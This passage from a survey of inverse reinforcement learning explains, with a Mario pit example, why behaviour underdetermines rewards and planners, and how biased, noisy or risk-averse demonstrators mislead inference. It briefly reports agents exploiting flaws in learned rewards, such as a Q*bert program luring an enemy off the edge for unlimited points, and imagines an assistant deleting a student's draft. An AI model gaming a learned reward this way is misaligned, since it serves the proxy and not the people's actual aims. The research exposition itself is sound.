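| −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| −22 | 26 | −2.8 | −17.2 |

However many choices we observe at the usual gap, we can't distinguish these utility functions, even though the last one rewards falling into the pit. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and a new environment changes the probabilities of the outcomes, then a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give the affected actions any value in the new environment.

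A second gap solves the problem in this example. If clearing is worth *c* and falling is worth *f*, the usual gap gives 0.6*c* + 0.4*f* = −2.8, and the easier one gives 0.9*c* + 0.1*f* = 6.8. The only solution is *c* = 10 and *f* = −22. Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that demonstrations in just two environments can be enough if the environments differ sufficiently.

### When we don't know how the person plans

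So far we have assumed that we know how the player turns wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their argument has five premises:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*).
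2. Any reward fits any policy if the planner can be anything. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always take the safe route.
3. A planner that always picks the best action under *R* behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action under −*R*. A player who avoids pits may want to keep lives and be good at it, or want to lose them and be bad at it.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward, because some of them are about as simple as any pair can be.
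5. The reasonable pair, which people would accept as an account of the person's wants and mistakes, is more complicated than these absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program can't work out what a person wants from behaviour, even using Occam's razor. More observation wouldn't help, because their argument already assumes that the program knows what the person would do in every situation. Observing the person in several environments wouldn't help either, because a player who wants to lose lives but is bad at it makes the same choice at every gap as a player who wants to keep them and is good at it.

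The potential loss is large. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, proves a lower limit on it. Suppose the return under *R* can range from −10 to 10. A policy that returns *v* under *R* returns −*v* under −*R*, so its regret is 10 − *v* under *R* and 10 + *v* under −*R*. The larger of these is at least 10, half the greatest possible regret. Both rewards fit the person's behaviour, so no policy can guarantee lower regret than this.

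To support premise 4, Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One absurd pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Given a description of the behaviour, either pair takes only a few more lines of code. Any other pair must also contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

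Premise 5 is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a reasonable pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. People's judgements about mistakes vary between cultures, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple rule for making such judgements, despite centuries of work on human rationality.

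This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. If people's actions come from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest description of those actions may have to include both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they are built from that description.

The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because its two extra minus signs matter once a machine takes the reward out of the pair and maximises it with its own planner. If the reward has the wrong sign, the machine works to make Mario fall. The signs wouldn't matter if we only wanted to predict the person, just as adding two minus signs to a theory in physics causes no problem when its predictions stay the same.

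### Assumptions that break the tie

Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility that preferences can be known. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*.

One such assumption is a limit on the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the preferences of simulated people choosing between doughnut shops, vegetarian cafés and noodle shops. The inference worked fairly well, but Evans and colleagues considered only six planners, none of which modelled a person trying to do badly. Even then, some results left more than one explanation open. For example, either the person's decisions were very noisy or the person had not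 foreseen that a nearby doughnut shop would be tempting.

If we assumed that people are at least slightly better than chance at getting what they want, we could rule out that the player wants to lose lives, but we still couldn't tell whether they value a life at 20 points or 60.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case for learning preferences with the help of a few assumptions. In the optimistic case, people label some examples of preferences and biases, and a program uses these to interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Without the labels, the program could predict what people write about their wants but would have no reason to treat it as true. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. For instance, the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion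 of disgust. The program would then misclassify cases outside the labelled examples, and so would a more intelligent program. Armstrong doesn't settle which case is correct.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests also comparing what people approve of with what they do. Both come from the same preferences, so if they differ, bias must have affected at least one. If a player often jumps into pits but rates recordings of those jumps poorly, the jumps are probably mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, and that a program can choose its questions to find out what matters to them. For example, the program could ask the player about the easier gap.

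However, approval is also behaviour, and a player who is bad at pursuing what they want might be equally bad at approving of it. Approval helps only if we assume that people mostly approve of what they want.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone, unless one already contains all the other's information about it. But most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities when the data come from a single environment. They therefore suggest collecting data from several environments, which helps if we already know how the person plans.

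### Choosing when many rewards fit

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with the data. Suppose an optimal player takes the safe route at the usual gap, where the jump is worth 5.2 − 0.4*L* for a life worth *L* points. Then *L* is at least 3. If the same player jumps at the easier gap, where the jump is worth 8.8 − 0.1*L*, then *L* is at most 48. The feasible set is therefore every value of *L* from 3 to 48. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats demonstrations, comparisons and other evidence in the same way, keeping only the rewards that satisfy every constraint.

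Suppose Mario now reaches a gap that he clears 80% of the time. The jump is worth 7.6 − 0.2*L*, so it beats the safe route if *L* is less than 18. Most existing methods settle on one arbitrary reward from the feasible set. If that reward has *L* = 10, Mario jumps, and if it has *L* = 30, he takes the safe route.

Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. The safe route loses at most 3 points (when *L* is 3) and the jump at most 6 (when *L* is 48), so Mario takes the safe route. If the program can choose at random, jumping a third of the time limits its expected loss to 2 points for any *L* in the set. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is too high, someone should collect more evidence before letting the program act.

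Regret also avoids a problem with worst-case planning in inverse reward design, where adding 10 to all of one candidate's scores could change the decision. Regret compares each action with the best one under the same candidate, so the added 10 cancels. Scale still matters, because doubling a candidate's scores doubles its regrets and gives it more influence on the result.

Worst-case choices can be too cautious and are often hard to compute. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average regret over the feasible set, which is equivalent to planning with the average reward. If every *L* from 3 to 48 is weighted equally, the average *L* is 25.5 and the jump is worth 2.5, so Mario again takes the safe route.

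But they show that counting every reward equally can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the person, so they weight the rewards to make every policy equally likely at the start. For an optimal player, the average reward is then 1 for each action the player took and 0 for every other action in the same states.

This is the same reward as in one of Mindermann and Armstrong's absurd pairs. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the direction buttons in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the program that planned with the average reward largely replayed the expert's actions. Planning with the average reward may be a sensible default when we know nothing else about the person, but in the corridor it would keep sending the character to the right even after someone swapped the doors, just as copying the player's actions would. To learn that the player wanted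 the better door, the program needs some information about what players usually want.

### Learning from several imperfect players

A feasible set of reward functions can be defined even if no demonstrator acts optimally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best possible. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

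Suppose a life is really worth 20 points. A cautious player always takes the safe route at the usual gap, which we know is at most 1 point worse than the best choice. So 5.2 − 0.4*L* is at most 5, and *L* is at least 0.5. A reckless player always jumps there, which we know is at most 6.8 points worse than the best choice. So 4 − (5.2 − 0.4*L*) is at most 6.8, and *L* is at most 20. The reckless player's bad choice still gives an upper limit on *L* because we know how much worse than the best choice it can be.

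Kim and colleagues proved that adding players can never enlarge the feasible set. They also proved that the set can come close to the one an optimal player would have given, even if nobody plays nearly optimally, provided that the players together cover enough situations and the limits are close to exact. By contrast, methods that look for the most probable reward tend to assign high values to whatever players do often, including their shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues constructed cases where maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods remain wrong by a fixed amount while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Experiments in a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model agreed with the theory.

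A reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, as it does with Ng and Russell's inequalities. The pit example excluded this reward only by assuming that progress counts. Kim and colleagues therefore need further rules for choosing a useful reward from the set.

Somebody also has to supply the limits. A limit is a claim about how well a player's choices serve what the player wants, so it is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe. If we wrongly believed that the reckless player's choice was at most 4 points worse than the best one, we would conclude that a life is worth at most 13 and exclude the true value of 20 from the set.

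## What if the person makes mistakes or dislikes risk?

A player who mistimes a jump and falls into a pit leaves the same recording as one who meant to fall. Kim and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming a limit on how much utility they lose, whatever their cause. Most methods instead assume that errors are random, as in noisily rational choice, and can infer the wrong utility function for a player whose errors follow a different pattern.

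### A slip that looks like a wish

Suppose Mario reaches a pit that the player can clear every time. Clearing it gains 10 points of progress, while falling loses 2 points and a life worth *L*. A program that treats falling as one of the player's options compares the value of clearing the pit, 10, with the value of falling, −2 − *L*. With *β* = 0.5, it gives a probability of falling of 0.98 if the player wants to lose lives (*L* = −20), 0.0025 if lives are worth nothing, and about one in nine million if a life is worth 20.

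If a player presses a button too late and falls into a pit, the program's best explanation after that single fall is that the player wanted to fall. Nine clean jumps at similar pits would rule this out, because a player who wanted to fall would hardly ever clear one. But because of the one fall, the ten attempts together still favour the explanation that lives are worth nothing to the player over the explanation that each life is worth 20, by about 21,000 to 1.

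A lower *β* reduces the effect of mistakes on the program's estimate. With *β* = 0.1, the same ten attempts favour a value of 20 over 0 by 1.3 to 1. But the program also learns less from every other choice. One safe choice at the usual gap, which Mario clears 60% of the time, raises the probability that a life is worth 20 from 0.50 to only 0.59, instead of 0.73.

Under noisily rational choice, worse mistakes are rarer, but a thumb slips about as often at a deadly pit as at a harmless one. A better model of slips adds a fixed chance, say 5%, that the press goes wrong whatever is at stake. Even with *β* back at 0.5, a fall is then only 1.05 times as likely if a life is worth nothing as if it is worth 20, so seeing a fall barely changes the program's belief.

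### Mistakes that repeat

Random slips are the easy case, because a person who slips now and then still does the best thing most of the time. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that, even with unlimited data, assuming noisily rational choice is sure to lead to the right policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites this result.

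Suppose an overconfident player values a life at 20 points but believes that Mario clears the usual gap 90% of the time, as he does the easier one. To this player, the jump looks worth 6.8 points against 4 for the safe route, so with *β* = 0.5 they jump 80% of the time. The program uses the true chance, 60%, and treats the player as if they knew it too. Its estimate of *L* is therefore the value that makes 5.2 − 0.4*L* equal to 6.8, which is −4. This would mean that the player sees losing a life as a gain of 4 points, and more recordings of the same player only increase the program's confidence in that wrong estimate.

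Short-sightedness causes a similar error. If a player doesn't think about lives until the last one is gone, they will jump as though lives were worth nothing, however much they regret it later.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. A model of noisily rational choice can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

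A program that assumes the wrong bias can still misread what a person wants. If it explains the late nights by an excessive taste for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

False beliefs also affect comparisons. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot stepping to the left edge of a grid, and another shows it moving towards the treasure on the right. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. If a program assumes the person understands the grid, it infers that they value the left edge itself.

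Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score a clip by its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

score = Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(*s*_T),

where *s*_T is the state in which the clip ends. The program learns both *r* and *V* from the person's choices, then discards *V*, which contains the false belief. It can separate the two because *V* counts only where a clip ends, while *r* counts at every step. If the person likes clips that end at the left edge but not clips that merely pass through it, the edge matters to them only for what they expect to come next.

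Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's goals even if *V* is wrong, as long as the person expects any clip's effects on the future to wear off eventually. This condition fits a game that restarts after Mario's last life better than one that ends for good.

### Learning the mistakes along with the rewards

People have too many biases for anyone to list, so Shah and colleagues tried learning them from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, the process that turns a reward into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward, so both versions of the method assume that the person plans the same way in every task. One version is also given the person's rewards for some of the tasks. The other is given no rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal and starts from a network trained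 to imitate an optimal planner.

They tested both on random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The demonstrators were programs:

- an optimal planner;
- a short-sighted planner that saw only nearby rewards;
- an overconfident planner that underestimated the risk of slipping sideways, and an underconfident one that overestimated it;
- two planners that overvalued immediate rewards, a "naive" one that didn't foresee giving in to a nearby temptation and a "sophisticated" one that took a detour to avoid it.

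Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with the reward, and the program had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisily rational | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
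|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. When no rewards were known, the learned planner had to start close to optimal, and without that start the average fell to 2.6%.

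But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this hurt performance far more than learning the biases helped. With an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator and 97.5% from the overconfident one, although the assumption was false for the latter. The same planner could fail badly with noisy demonstrators, and it recovered 8.7% from the noisy version of the optimal one.

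In these grids, noise did far more damage than bias. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, and a program with that information can do nearly everything right. Bias matters more in the pit example, because whether Mario should jump depends on how much a life is worth relative to progress, and overconfidence distorts the program's estimate of that value.

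### Learning from people whose goals are known

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark with a simpler method, called supervised reward inference. They skipped the planner and trained a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples where the reward was already known. On the grids, they used 5,000 examples for training and 2,000 for validation, then inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. The network came close to the maximum score with all twelve demonstrators, and in every case did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards. The difficulty Shah and colleagues had in 2019 therefore came mostly from their approximate planner.

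The method also works when the demonstrator isn't really attempting the task. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach a point or carry an object to one. They scored each robot by how close it got on average, with 0 for the starting distance and 1 for the goal.

| Task | What the demonstrations showed | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
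| Reach a point | Circling the mirror image of the goal | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Carry an object | Circling the mirror image of the goal | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Carry an object | Reaching towards the goal without touching the object | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Imitation and adversarial IRL scored zero or less in all three cases. Consistent mistakes were easier to handle than random ones, the reverse of what happens with *β*. If an arm always goes to the mirror image of its goal, a network trained on enough examples can infer the goal exactly, whereas random movement destroys information that no method can recover.

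All this depends on knowing the rewards in the training examples. For the robot arm, the researchers used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for carrying an object after demonstrations of circling fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states missed places that the robot might explore, the robot sometimes exploited flaws in the learned reward.

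One could create such examples for a person by setting goals, such as asking a player to collect as many coins as possible one afternoon and to finish levels without losing a life on another. A program could learn how the player's actions fall short of each goal and use that to interpret their ordinary play. But the guarantee holds only if the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use, and a player may make different mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Also, no one can supply the true reward for values that people can't write down.

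### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that it can, but only under contrived conditions.

Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, such as how long to hold a button, and a program is used to infer whether a person prefers short or long presses. It observes one press of length 0.9 and infers a preference for long ones. Now suppose that people who prefer short presses also have a habit of making presses very close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the habit hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the program's model of them is almost perfect even though it omits the habit. Yet the observed press is much stronger evidence for a preference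 for short presses than for long ones.

Hong and colleagues proved that an example like this exists for any model of the person and any set of recorded actions, as long as actions can vary continuously. Even if the model is arbitrarily close to the truth in every situation, the squared error in the reward's parameters can be more than half the largest possible. The construction places the person's quirks at exactly the recorded actions, and real biases are unlikely to follow that pattern.

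Their positive result rules such quirks out. It assumes that the data would single out one reward if the model were right, and that the log-probability of each action is a smoothly curved function of the reward's parameters, with a single peak. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Let *θ* be the true parameters and *θ̃* the inferred ones. Then

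E‖*θ̃* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *c* measures how sharply the curve bends, and *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's. The squared error therefore grows at most linearly with *D*. To halve the bound on the distance itself, the model has to cut *D* to a quarter.

Hong and colleagues also bound *D* for particular biases, but these bounds are loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on *D* is 1,000 times the person's error about the probabilities in the game. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which guarantees very little in practice.

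The researchers simulated demonstrators in three small grids who were either short-sighted or too sure of their control, and the error in the reward rose only gradually with *D*. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this imitation into their model of the player, their estimate of where the player wanted to land became steadily more accurate.

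That is encouraging, although the unknown reward in each of these tests was a single number. It is also hard to know when the guarantee applies, because *D* compares the model with the person at the person's *true* reward, which the program doesn't know. For the overconfident player who values a life at 20, the model predicts jumping 3% of the time and the player jumps 80% of the time, so both *D* and the error are large. But at the program's inferred value of −4, the model predicts jumping 80% of the time and seems to fit perfectly.

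### Disliking risk

A player can avoid a gamble without making a mistake. The calculations so far assumed that the player cares only about the average number of points, but many people would rather have 4 points for certain than take a gamble that averages slightly more.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, represent a person's attitude to risk by applying a curve *U* to the total return. The person then maximises the average of *U*(return) instead of the average return. A curve that flattens out describes someone who dislikes risk, a curve that steepens describes someone who seeks it, and a straight line gives ordinary IRL. Lazzati and Metelli use "utility" to mean only this curve, separate from the reward, which describes the task. In the broader sense of the term, the curve and the reward together make up the person's utility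 function.

Take a player who doesn't care about lives at all and whose curve over progress is *u*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/4). At the usual gap, the two options are worth

- jump: 0.6 × *u*(10) + 0.4 × *u*(−2) = 0.6 × 0.918 − 0.4 × 0.649 = 0.29;
- safe route: *u*(4) = 0.63.

The player takes the safe route, as would someone who values a life at 20 points. A program that assumes the player is neutral about risk and always chooses the best option will infer that a life is worth at least 3 points to this player, when it is worth nothing.

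We can separate the two explanations by removing the risk. Suppose the player can either lose a life and gain a certain 6 points of progress, or lose no lives and gain the usual 4. A player who dislikes risk but doesn't care about lives takes the 6 points. A player who avoided the jump because a life is worth at least 3 points refuses, because the offer is worth at most 3 to them. The program can vary the offer to find the value of a life. If the player is indifferent between 4 points and a certain 9 points with the loss of a life, a life is worth 5. The program can then use the player's choices at risky gaps to work out the curve. Removing the risk works because, as Lazzati and Metelli prove, the curve doesn't affect the best policy when outcomes are certain.

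The distinction matters because a machine should trade a life for 6 certain points on behalf of one player but not the other. It should presumably respect a dislike of risk, which is consistent with the standard axioms for choosing between lotteries, but correct for an overconfident player's false belief about the gap.

Risk attitudes can also make behaviour depend on the past. If utility is the square root of points, a player with 2 points takes the safe route at the usual gap, because √6 = 2.45 is more than 0.6 × √12 + 0.4 × √0 = 2.08. With 100 points, the same player jumps, because 0.6 × √110 + 0.4 × √98 = 10.25 is more than √104 = 10.20. Ordinary IRL models a player as behaving the same way in the same place, so it would treat one of these choices as noise.

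### Many curves fit as well

Even if we know the reward, behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the utility curve. For curves of the form 1 − exp(−*x*/*k*), a smaller *k* means a stronger dislike of risk. A player who doesn't care about lives takes the safe route at the usual gap for any *k* below 14.8, so we can't tell from that choice whether *k* is 4 or 2. At the easier gap, which Mario clears 90% of the time, a player with *k* = 4 jumps and one with *k* = 2 doesn't.

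Lazzati and Metelli prove that two curves that fit the same behaviour perfectly can have no best policy in common when either the probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost ideal under one curve can be much worse under the other. Knowing every best policy for every possible combination of probabilities and rewards would be enough to identify the curve. Nobody could collect that much data, but the result suggests that varied environments help here too.

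They also tried the model on 15 members of their laboratory, using a game with four levels and five moves. Players could stay on their level for modest pay, try to climb for no pay, or take double pay at a 20% risk of dropping a level. Participants said what they would do at each point, given different amounts of money already won. Ten of the 15 made different choices depending on their winnings.

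The researchers then measured how far each participant's strategy fell short of the best strategy under several curves. The average shortfall was 28% with a straight line, 13% with a square-root curve and 45% with a risk-seeking curve. The researchers also derived a personal curve for each participant from questions about single gambles, but the shortfall with these was 22%, worse than with the square root. People's answers about single gambles were therefore an imperfect guide to how they played over several moves. For two participants, every curve fitted almost perfectly, so their attitude to risk could not be inferred from the game.

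These were hypothetical choices by a few people who understood the mathematics, and Lazzati and Metelli caution that the square root might do worse in other games. They also gave the program the reward for every outcome. They leave open the problem of inferring the reward and the curve together, which a program would have to do when learning from someone playing Mario.

### When the judge doesn't look closely

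Asking people to compare options avoids errors caused by lack of skill, but it introduces errors caused by inattention. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people may split evenly between two options either because the options are about equally good or because the difference is large but hard to notice. The usual Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

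Xing gives each pair of options its own *β*, which is higher when the difference between them is easier to see. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then *η* + *β*Δ, where Δ is the difference in reward on careful reflection and *η* is any default tendency, such as favouring the option shown first. Even if *η* is zero, we can learn only the product *β*Δ from the choices, so collecting more of them can't distinguish a small difference from a larger one that is hard to see. Low attention also increases the number of judgements needed to find out which option is better, and halving *β* roughly quadruples it.

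Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose three recordings, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. Most people choose the better recording in every pair. But a single score for each recording can't reproduce all three percentages, and the best-fitting scores put B above A because B beats C much more often than A does.

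Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on the website Chatbot Arena. Cycles that no single score per model could explain made up about 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and pooling votes from different people on different questions may have caused it.

Response times may add information that choices lack. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time carried some. The differences were plain to see, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether response times would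 reveal a flaw that nobody noticed.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

A middle course between assuming one bias and learning any bias is to list several kinds of error and estimate how strong each is. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* for language models playing games where private gain conflicts with the common good. Their utility function weighs the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimate how much the player discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how precisely it picks the best action, how much it tends to repeat its actions, and how often it acts at random. The chance of acting at random works like the fixed 5% chance of a slip at the pit.

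Models that estimated preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than models that assumed perfect planning. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. But preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaire-style tests didn't consistently predict what the language models did in the games.

To check the method, Abels and colleagues also instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, which is rarely possible with people. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, with some differences between models and games. However, the method can correct only for the errors on its list, which does not include mistaken beliefs about how the game works. A player with such beliefs, like the overconfident Mario player, could still seem to want outcomes that it failed to foresee.

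## How have learned utility functions been tested so far?

Abels and colleagues could check their inferences because they had told the language models which preferences to follow. Nobody has such a record of a person's preferences, so anyone testing a learned utility function has to use a substitute, such as a reward they wrote themselves, a game score or somebody's judgement, and what a good result means depends on which substitute they use.

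Suitable data on people are also hard to find. In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* (2020), Stuart Armstrong asked for records of more than a thousand people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances. Readers suggested chess, eBay auctions, elections, online dating and recordings of Minecraft play. Chess players usually want to win, but in most of the other cases we would have to guess what each person wanted.

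### Programs with known rewards

Many tests use a program in place of a person. Researchers write a reward function, have the program pursue it with built-in errors, and give the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method the program's behaviour but not its reward function. Because they know the true reward function, they can score the result exactly, as Shah and colleagues did using programs with built-in biases.

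*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) tested a method that learns from several imperfect demonstrators at once. The method assumes that they share a true reward *r*, but that demonstrator *i* acts on *r* + *εᵢ* with consistency *βᵢ*, where *εᵢ* is a personal bias. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert, and the paper proves that it can do only as well as the average demonstrator if everyone contributes equally.

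Researchers created five simulated demonstrators for each of 121 combinations of bias and consistency in a grid world, and repeated every combination 100 times. Their method improved on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by 30.3% on average. In one grid, with rewards in three corners, the demonstrators went to one corner too often. Maximum-entropy IRL overvalued that corner, while the new method removed the bias.

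However, the researchers generated the errors with the same formula that the method uses to explain them. They also drew the biases at random around zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators, whereas people's biases may all point the same way. Suppose two overconfident Mario players both value a life at 20 points, but jump as if it were worth −4 and 8. The method could explain their jumps with a shared value of 20 and biases of −24 and −12, or with a shared value of 2 and biases of −6 and 6. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases in the neural-network version of their method, because otherwise it could explain everything by bias. In this example, the penalty would favour the incorrect shared value of 2, because it requires smaller biases.

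A known reward is also of little use if the environment doesn't let it affect behaviour. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tested a method that sorts demonstrations by the reward behind them and works out how many rewards there are. The demonstrators moved around a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. One type liked red and disliked blue, and the other had the opposite tastes. The method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly.

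When the researchers added a third type of program, which liked black, the method found three groups but often put trajectories in the wrong one. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grid turned out to contain no blue objects, so a program that liked blue could only avoid red. Only one of 20 random grids contained red, blue and black objects, and the method scored 0.48 on that grid because the programs that liked blue and those that liked black still took overlapping paths.

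The reward estimates were poor even where the sorting was perfect. After scaling each list of reward weights to length 1, Katupilla and Lakshminath found an average distance of 1.36 between the learned and true weights. Two such lists at right angles, meaning they have nothing in common, are 1.41 apart. This distance may overstate the error, because different weights can produce the same behaviour, but a program can evidently tell two kinds of people apart without learning much about what either wants.

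### High scores from a poor reward

Researchers usually treat the score in Atari games as the true reward. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) used the score to test T-REX, a method that learns from ranked recordings. T-REX trains a neural network to give the better of two recordings a higher total reward, and a second program then learns to maximise that reward.

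The demonstrators were partly trained programs, which supplied twelve recordings of each game. The researchers blacked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't read them. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration.

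T-REX scored highest in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid pursued by a snake called Coily. It reached 32,346 points, while the best demonstration scored 800. Yet the learned reward agreed poorly with the true score when Brown and colleagues compared the two on recordings of varying quality. The program had found that it could score repeatedly by getting Coily to jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), another study that hid the score, programs also found a loophole in Q\*bert worth almost unlimited points.

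A program trained on an inaccurate learned reward can therefore still earn a high true score. Tien and colleagues found the reverse in robots, whose learned rewards ranked new pairs well but led to failure. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other.

In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long, close games over winning. The agent trained on this reward still did slightly better than the best demonstration, losing by 2 points on average instead of 6.

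### Recorded human play

Several public datasets contain recordings of people playing Atari games. Kurin and colleagues (2017) collected play in five games for *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* and noted that IRL researchers could use the data by ignoring the rewards. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on novices' play from this dataset. T-REX clearly beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man.

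*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang et al., 2019) recorded people's eye movements as well as their button presses. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, which gave players time to think and helped them play at an expert level. The recordings are therefore good demonstrations, but less useful for testing whether a method can cope with human mistakes.

In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these recordings to train T-REX on 20 games, using up to 300 minutes of play per game. In a second version, they penalised the reward network for ignoring the parts of the screen that players looked at. They also trained a program to copy the players' actions. These are some of the average scores with 300 minutes of play.

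| Game | Copying | T-REX | T-REX with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 53 | 438 |
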